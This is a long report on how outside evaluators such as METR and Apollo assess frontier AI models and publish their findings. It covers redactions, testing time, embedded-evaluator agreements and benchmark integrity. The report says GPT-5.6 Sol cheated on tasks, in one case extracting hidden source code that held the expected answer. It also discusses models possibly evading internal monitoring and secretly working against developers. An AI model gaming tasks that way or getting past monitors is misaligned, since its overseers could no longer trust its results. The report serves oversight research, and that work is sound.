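By June 2026, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under the same terms, its main measurement had stopped working. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

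- about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, with a range from 5 to 40 hours;
- 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

The same choice had moved the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by only about an hour. METR considered none of the new figures robust. It nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Its two reasons were the long-term trend in AI and "other benchmark scores shared with us by OpenAI".

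In seven months, OpenAI's information went from supporting METR's measurement to partly replacing it. The conclusion may well have been correct. But a trend can't show whether a particular model departs from it, so apart from METR's inconclusive tests, the only evidence specific to this model was a set of scores OpenAI had chosen to share.

METR also came to rely more on information from Anthropic. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not because the tasks were no longer hard enough. The results looked consistent with the usual trend, and Anthropic supplied "a small amount of additional evidence" that this reading was correct. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) based its assessment primarily on information from the company: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire,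 and an interview with an Anthropic employee who tracks AI's effect on research. METR supplemented these with its own tests.

METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 later that month under an unpaid agreement, whose terms also differed from OpenAI's. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic "had the opportunity to review and edit the text", and METR signed off on the final version, which Anthropic printed in its system card. The sign-off gave METR a veto over any wording it could not accept, although a right to edit sounds more intrusive than a right to approve. Readers don't see the first draft, so they cannot tell whether Anthropic corrected a typing error or softened a finding.

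METR also limited the purpose of its summary to examining whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic. It did not mean to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In the opening summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports its own determination that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers and has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It adds, as it did for Claude Fable 5.1, that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That is literally true, but a reader who stops there will probably think an outsider checked the determination, which METR expressly said it was not trying to do.

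METR (2026) published its summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but the observations dated from 23 September. By November METR had finished a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic using much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment for its broader view. The system card therefore contained an earlier opinion that METR had since had the chance to improve on.

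### How long evaluators have had

Evaluators rely on developers' information partly because they lack time. Most of the figures below come from miclchen's list, and the last two come from METR's own summaries.

| Model | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | METR | 12 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
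| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
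| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |

None of these testing periods reaches the European code's 20 business days. Companies often don't disclose testing times, so the table may not be typical. The number of days can also overstate how much usable time the evaluator had. METR had already used eight days of its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when OpenAI told it about the bug and the need to rerun its tests.

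There is no clear trend in the number of days, but the work has grown. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 tasks, many of them short. It ran Opus 5.5 on five, chosen mainly to test difficult work that takes a long time. Ten days is reasonable for running a finished set of tests, but much too short for developing new ones when the old ones have become too easy for a model. METR said it would have needed new tests to put an upper limit on Mythos 5.

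### How METR judges redactions

METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models pose little danger of a particular kind. The first report covered "sabotage risk", the danger that a model would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see exactly what the public version would omit. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, also draws on an unredacted version and discusses both the redactions and Anthropic's argument.

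A redaction can be objectionable because the missing material would change the conclusion, or because the developer had no good reason to remove it. METR's published criteria mostly address the first problem. In its reports on OpenAI's models, METR asks whether the company's review changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone. In a May 2026 report on four companies, it mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called "a subjective judgment call". METR accepts that developers may redact material to protect sensitive intellectual property and technical details they have shared in confidence.

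These criteria work for redacted text, but not for evidence that a report never included. METR (2026) faced this problem when it reviewed the part on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, but the report's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. It tried to mark where private evidence had informed its own conclusions, and it had also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions.

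METR expected Anthropic to update the public version of its report, and published that review in both its original form and an updated version that covered the expected changes, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). It had done the same in March, when it reviewed the versions of the Opus 4.6 report that Anthropic gave it on 11 February and 3 March (METR, 2026). Publishing both versions is a simple way to remove much of the uncertainty about private exchanges, because readers can see what changed after the evaluator and the company talked. METR's short summaries for system cards would also benefit from this.

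### Four companies and a silent exit

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was METR's most ambitious attempt to reduce developers' control over its text. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and a wide range of private information. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

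No company had the right to approve that report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to give them notice, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This was, as METR said, a meaningful improvement on its earlier arrangements, but it did not apply to the testing of individual models. About a month later, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff were approving METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol.

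Each company could also withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its private information. A company could therefore have left because it disliked its private report. Under such terms, the public can't tell whether an absent company declined to take part, was never invited, or withdrew after reading a draft.

METR also acknowledged that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the process and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

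Leaving out claims one can't defend is good practice, but METR describes doing so only for "unflattering" claims. If it removed weak criticism but kept weak praise, the report would lean slightly towards the companies even though every remaining sentence was sound. We can't tell from the admission how large that effect was, but it does establish that dependence on access influences decisions at an evaluator that takes no money from AI companies and is unusually open about its methods. It would be surprising if other evaluators were unaffected.

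METR's stated rules for working with companies address some of these pressures. It accepts free use of models but no payment, and it promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. METR (2026) also tells its staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information. Developers would probably not share secrets without such a rule, but it means that a METR researcher who knows from private evidence that a company's public claim is misleading can't say so in an interview or on social media. The published report, with whatever the company agreed to release, may be the only place where the researcher can disclose it.

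### Checking a private assurance

Readers can check some of this work. Once a model is public, other people can repeat the capability tests, and METR may freely publish the parts of its OpenAI evaluations that used only what has since become public. Readers can also compare forecasts with later results. METR forecast a ceiling of 20 hours for OpenAI's models until about May 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, evaluated in June, scored about 11 hours by METR's standard method and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The forecast looks sound if one accepts METR's scoring method, and METR published enough for readers to judge that method themselves.

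Statements about training and internal practice are much harder to check. An ordinary user can't find out whether OpenAI put pressure on a model's chain of thought, or whether its researchers had seen a result that contradicted METR's. Readers can at best treat the conclusion as conditional on such statements being true. If each of the five assumptions behind the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report independently had a 95% chance of being true, there would be a 77% chance that all five were true. The figure would be closer to 95% if a company tends to be careful or careless about all its answers at once. One false assumption would not necessarily make the conclusion wrong, but readers can't work out how much it would matter without seeing how METR used the private details.

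Publishing an assurance helps because a developer that has publicly denied training a model to hide its reasoning has something to lose if an employee or a court document later contradicts the denial. This works better for precise statements than vague ones, which is a good reason to publish the developer's exact words instead of a summary.

Developers have a real argument for keeping some evidence private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced employee-like access for a METR team, explains that some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to let evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready to rely on such judgments. Cotra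 argues that companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can vouch for private accounts because accountants broadly agree on what the accounts should contain. AI evaluators have no such agreement, so when they keep the evidence private, other researchers can't challenge their reasoning or improve on it.

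In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR counted OpenAI's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments" as a positive sign, partly because OpenAI had told it about incidents the monitoring had caught. METR added that a normal pre-release evaluation could not establish whether future models were learning to evade the monitoring. Later in the year, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system from the inside. They found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. The monitoring did exist and had caught real incidents when METR reported on it in June, but METR could not have told readers then how easily a model might get past it.

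## Who decides what evaluators inside a company may publish?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator's staff work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, so they can check many of the assurances that METR had to take on trust in its earlier reports. They also see much more that the developer wants to keep secret, and the public benefits only from what the evaluator may publish. By early December both companies had signed agreements with evaluators, and both had kept the right to cut confidential evidence from the evaluators' reports.

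### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first pledge in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked every frontier company to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could verify its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now," he wrote, as quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). He also said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

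The companies made a weaker promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's summary, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A developer could keep that promise by giving one evaluator a week with a finished model and approving every word of its report.

Amodei's promise was stronger, but it covered only "key findings". A finding is a conclusion, such as "the risk is low", and an evaluator can be free to publish its conclusion but not the evidence for it. Most of the trouble since September has been about the evidence.

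### What the companies asked for in private

On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to Stan's (2026) summary of the Reuters story, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, more than three weeks after Altman's pledge. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

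The companies feared that people who had worked inside one laboratory would take its secrets to another. One of the sources told Reuters that the parties had discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

Both precautions would protect secrets but make the evaluators less independent. An engineer with doubts about a safety test will probably discuss them less frankly if a colleague from the company is in the room. A ban on working at two companies would make an evaluator more dependent on the one it had chosen, because it would have no other access if the relationship broke down. It would also stop anyone from comparing the companies at first hand, and qualified evaluators are already scarce. Neither company seems to have imposed such a ban on whole organisations, since METR now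 has agreements with both. A ban that applied only to individual staff would do much less harm.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not describe all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept the right to review and approve reports while the firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, it usually removed secret details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

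The companies concede a good deal in these replies. A right to sign off a report is editorial control in the ordinary sense, and Amodei's pledge, as Reuters quotes it, made no exception for new evaluators. Anthropic has a sensible reason for wanting to check a new firm's work, since an inexperienced evaluator may misread a test result or publish something dangerous by mistake. But a right to correct errors and redact dangerous material would deal with both problems. Under a sign-off rule, a new evaluator has to earn the right to publish without approval from the company it is judging, and it will know this when it writes its first few reports. OpenAI's promise also has a gap. If evaluators may disclose only "large" cuts, someone has to decide what counts as large, and removing one number can matter more than removing ten pages.

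Stan also mentions a contract seen by Reuters that apparently let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. The sentence is ambiguous and doesn't identify the company. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced terms that give evaluators nearly as much freedom, so it would be unwise to read the sentence as describing either company's terms.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, two days after the Reuters story. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues.

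The publication rules were better than any METR had previously had for testing a single company's models. According to Сизов's (2026) account of the announcement, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic gave up any veto over publication. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

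The last of these rights matters most, because it gives Anthropic a reason to avoid unreasonable redactions. When OpenAI's lawyers approved METR's earlier reports, readers had to rely on METR's assurance that the cuts were harmless. Now METR can say that a cut was unjustified. But it would be criticizing its host, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. METR may therefore be reluctant to complain, so even a mild complaint is probably stronger evidence of a problem than it looks.

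Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work. METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and relies on funding from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

In September Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying for the work, but said in the same announcement that this is not how it should work, according to an earlier story in The Next Web that Stan cites. In its October post, Anthropic similarly wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially.

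Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the conflict, but the experiments on disclosure give little reason to think that admitting a conflict removes it. Accenture may be too large to need Anthropic's money, but the person who manages the account may still need the client, as at the big audit firms. If Anthropic also treats Faculty as a new evaluator, it will be both paying for the reports and approving them, which is close to the arrangement that the September pledges were supposed to replace.

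Gyges argued in September that even METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the independence rules for accountants.

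The October terms concern what METR may publish, so they don't address any of this. The point about authority is the hardest to dismiss. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners keep most of their findings confidential, and METR must keep some of its findings confidential too. But the examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change its behaviour, and the bank can't ask them to leave.

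### The first big report

METR published its first large study from inside Anthropic on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which matters because a company whose models help build better models could advance faster than anyone can test the results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

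METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

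Readers can see only part of the basis for these numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

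A right to redact "any non-public information" is much broader than the categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. An older agreement may explain the difference, because METR began the work on 12 August, before Amodei's pledge. Some of what Anthropic cut, such as details of its models' architecture, might also have fallen within the new categories. But Anthropic could have applied its new terms to the report, which came out after it announced them, and neither the company nor METR has made clear which rules applied.

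The redactions make it hard to know how much confidence the estimate deserves. On Anthropic's version of a public benchmark index, METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Someone with only these figures might reasonably believe that Anthropic had sped up slightly or nearly tripled its pace. The redacted evidence may have narrowed that range for METR, but METR warns that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Other researchers might interpret it differently if they could see it.

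So Anthropic kept Amodei's promise as worded. METR published its key findings, and there is no sign that Anthropic edited them. METR also published a disagreement with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out on the same day under the same redaction rights. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

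METR also found that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. The private report's central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

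A reader of the August report would probably have concluded that Anthropic was comfortably below a doubling. Nobody could have corrected that impression without seeing the private version, so the episode is good evidence that embedded evaluators are worth having even under restrictive terms. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would tolerate a more damaging finding, because METR disagreed about an early warning but accepted the company's main conclusion.

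### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement and the terms that Apollo Research published. OpenAI gives the assessors some of the internal resources its researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, "based on what each evaluation needs". An employee can usually follow a problem from one system to the next, whereas an assessor with access to selected systems has to either know in advance where to look or ask.

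**Apollo Research** has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It is testing whether models could secretly work against their developers, and has divided the question into four claims: that training did not reward this, that tough tests don't provoke it, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. In the first stage, Apollo gets selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of changes during training, and behaviour flagged by OpenAI's monitoring. It will publish two reports, including the questions it couldn't assess.

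METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR would set its own priorities and could examine checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. The two organisations have also agreed in principle to test OpenAI's monitoring system again, after an exercise earlier in the autumn exposed new weaknesses.

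Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money shows some independence, but a company that OpenAI recently tried to buy is still an odd choice of assessor.

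**Transluce**, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems, is the fourth.

Apollo's terms on publication are the most detailed of the four. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. It may not publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless it can confirm it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

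The attestation rule is defensible because employees misremember things, and a formal statement from the company is more reliable than a remark over lunch. A formal statement also gives the public a precise claim that OpenAI would be embarrassed to retract. But the rule gives OpenAI control over the kind of information an embedded evaluator is best placed to collect. If an engineer tells Apollo that the team skipped a safety check, and no document records the omission, OpenAI can keep this out of the report by declining to confirm it.

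Apollo's right to report a refusal limits the damage, because readers then know that something is missing. How much they learn depends on how specific Apollo can be. "OpenAI declined to attest to one statement about its safety checks" would lead readers to ask awkward questions, whereas "OpenAI declined some requests for attestation" could refer to almost anything.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the four organisations good choices, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. Former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which is plausible, but citing this weaker commitment let it claim to have kept its word without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September.

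The table applies the four questions about independence to both companies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluators? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | Donors fund METR, and Anthropic supplies free use of its models. Anthropic pays Accenture. | OpenAI generally offers to pay outside assessors. METR accepts no payment. |
| Who controls the text? | METR writes it, and Anthropic can redact but not veto. Anthropic signs off reports by new evaluators. | Apollo writes it, and OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence. Facts known only from employees need OpenAI's attestation. |
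| Who decides whether they are invited back? | Anthropic | OpenAI |

The September pledges changed the answer to the third question but not to the first or last. Anthropic gives METR broader access than OpenAI gives anyone. Anthropic's stated publication terms are also better, though its first big report came out under a looser rule than the one it advertised.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have better reasons for secrecy than avoiding embarrassment. If Anthropic has found a way to double the pace of its research, publishing the method would help every other laboratory do the same, including those that take less care. That should concern anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast to be made safe. Some information could also help people misuse a model or get past its safeguards. And a mistaken redaction is easier to fix than a mistaken publication, because a company can restore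 a paragraph later but can't recall it once it is published.

Secrecy also makes access possible. METR could read the private version of Anthropic's risk report because Anthropic trusted that most of it would stay private. If evaluators could publish whatever they saw, companies would show them less, and no law currently obliges companies to show them anything. Companies also have reason to fear leaks to competitors. Even an honest evaluator can't forget how one laboratory trains its models when moving to the next. Reuters reports that the companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings, so a single leak could cost more than the entire evaluation industry earns.

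The facts a company wants to keep secret are often the same ones readers need as evidence. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the laboratories told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. METR's study illustrates the problem. Suppose a company's models are improving twice as fast as they did last year. If the company has also quadrupled its computing power and doubled its staff, AI may have contributed very little to the faster progress. If computing and staff have hardly changed, AI is probably responsible for most of it, and the company may be approaching the kind of self-accelerating research that its safety policies are meant to detect. Readers need the computing and staff figures to tell these cases apart, but competitors would want them to work out how to catch up. Anthropic lists computing and training information among the things it considers commercially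 sensitive.

A company can therefore remove the evidence that would let outsiders check a conclusion, and it can give the same reason whether it is acting in good faith or bad. Apollo's protection against redactions made "simply" because a finding is unfavourable doesn't help much, since a damaging passage about training will nearly always contain something confidential too.

On 27 November the British MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's study and requested the full text. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White, refused on 4 December. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White (2026) wrote, calling it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a good reason not to publish material does not justify withholding it from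 a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's argument is good. White defends the redactions in the letter by saying that the missing information could accelerate other developers, and a committee of MPs is not developing a model. Anthropic could still object that committees leak, or that every other parliament would ask for a copy too. The MPs would also need technical advisers to make sense of the evidence, and there are few qualified people who don't already work with the companies.

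## What happens when benchmark makers work with developers before a release?

A benchmark score leaves less room for argument than an evaluator's report because it is a single number from a fixed set of problems. It can't be partly redacted, and anyone can compare it with the previous model's score. But the score depends on the test conditions, which a developer can influence by working with the benchmark maker before a release. OpenAI paid for one well-known benchmark and could see most of the answers. Meta tried out 27 versions of a model on another. On a third, OpenAI made headlines with the score of a version of its o3 model that it never put on sale.

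### FrontierMath and the answers OpenAI could see

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. The benchmark consists of mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch keeps nearly all of them private so that models can't be trained on them. In December, OpenAI demonstrated o3 and reported a score of just over 25%, when earlier models had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025).

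OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. It commissioned 300 problems and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned "holdout" set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, so OpenAI could practise on problems that its rivals didn't have.

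Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only ahead of the o3 demonstration. It then named OpenAI as a partner, but didn't disclose who owned the problems or could see the answers. Those facts came out after an Epoch contractor complained online, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that most contributors had expected the questions and answers to stay fully private.

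The contract explains only part of this silence. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied in the same discussion that Epoch had been "contractually limited in what we could say". But by Epoch's own account, the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch didn't tell many of them.

Besiroglu also disclosed that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this promise. But a developer can benefit from a set of answers without training on them, for example by using them to choose between two versions of a model. The contractor had heard second-hand that OpenAI used the problems for validation, which usually means making choices of this kind.

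Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately. But he added that "Epoch can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model" on the holdout set, which was still unfinished, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The case gives little reason to think the score was false, but nobody independent could confirm it when it made the news. Even the finished holdout set would provide only a rough check, because a model that can solve a quarter of such problems could score anywhere from about 13% to 37% on 50 of them by chance.

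Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to publish both. FrontierMath's page now has a permanent notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. In June 2026, Epoch also corrected errors in 42% of the problems, so today's scores aren't directly comparable with o3's. Secrecy may have made those errors harder to find, since few outside mathematicians could look for them. Epoch also sells access to the programs that check solutions to *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a separate collection of unsolved problems. It commits to offering that access uniformly and to no one exclusively, which is a clear improvement on the 2024 deal.

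### Chatbot Arena and the best of 27

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, compares models using visitors' votes instead of an answer key. A visitor types a question, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. Developers can enter unreleased models under false names and see the results privately.

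Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted these hidden entries between January and March 2025. Google had 10, and Meta had 27 before its Llama 4 release, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for images. A developer could publish the score of its favourite entry and drop the rest. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they acknowledge this.

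A developer that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score gets an inflated result, even if the versions are equally good. Suppose a model's true score is 1,200 and each test adds or subtracts 10 points with equal probability. One test gives 1,200 on average. With two identical versions, both score low only one time in four, so the better score is 1,210 three times in four and averages 1,205. With five versions, the best score averages just over 1,209, about nine points above the true score.

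Real errors vary more smoothly than this. If they follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the best of *n* scores exceeds the true score on average by *σ* times a number that grows slowly with *n*. That number is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

| Versions tested | Expected inflation if *σ* = 5 | Expected inflation if *σ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 points | 6 points |
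| 10 | 8 points | 15 points |
| 27 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 50 | 11 points | 22 points |

Singh and colleagues' own estimate was much larger, though they state it inconsistently. They report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. They also ran a real test by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

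LMArena rejected much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the size of the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena's own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and found that it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. LMArena also said the gap between the two copies was ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlapped.

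The operators' estimate of the size of the effect is better supported. Their 11 points is what the formula gives for 50 versions if *σ* is about 5, a plausible figure for a model with thousands of votes. The margins of error on the two Cohere copies were about 20 points either way, which implies a *σ* of about 10. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would require a *σ* of about 65. But the objection still holds if the gap between the copies is noise, because a developer who picks the highest score is exploiting noise. New votes correct the inflation, but if the operators pool them with the old ones, the correction is slow and comes after the launch-day headlines. An inflation of 20 points, for example, falls to 10 only once there are as many new votes as old.

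A developer's versions usually differ in quality as well as luck. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. That's fair if the developer then releases that model, although "best" means the one Arena's voters prefer. Critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal build instead of the public one, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the company had fudged the results, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

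The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any developer may enter as many versions as capacity allows, and that it tested nine for Cohere. Singh and colleagues found no private entries from academic laboratories, and say that Cohere learned of the practice only after asking the operators about something else. The policy could therefore mostly benefit companies that know how to use it, even though it is public.

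Each extra entry also gives the developer more of the visitors' questions. When Singh and colleagues went from one private version to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then trained a small model with increasing amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on the Arena itself. The result still suggests that the data would be useful to developers.

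### The o3 that nobody could buy

The ARC Prize Foundation designs its ARC-AGI puzzles to be easy for people and hard for machines. In December 2024 it appeared on OpenAI's livestream to announce o3's results on the first version, ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called the results "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it again for *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

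| Model | Setting | Score on the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, December 2024 | Low compute, 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, December 2024 | High compute, 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
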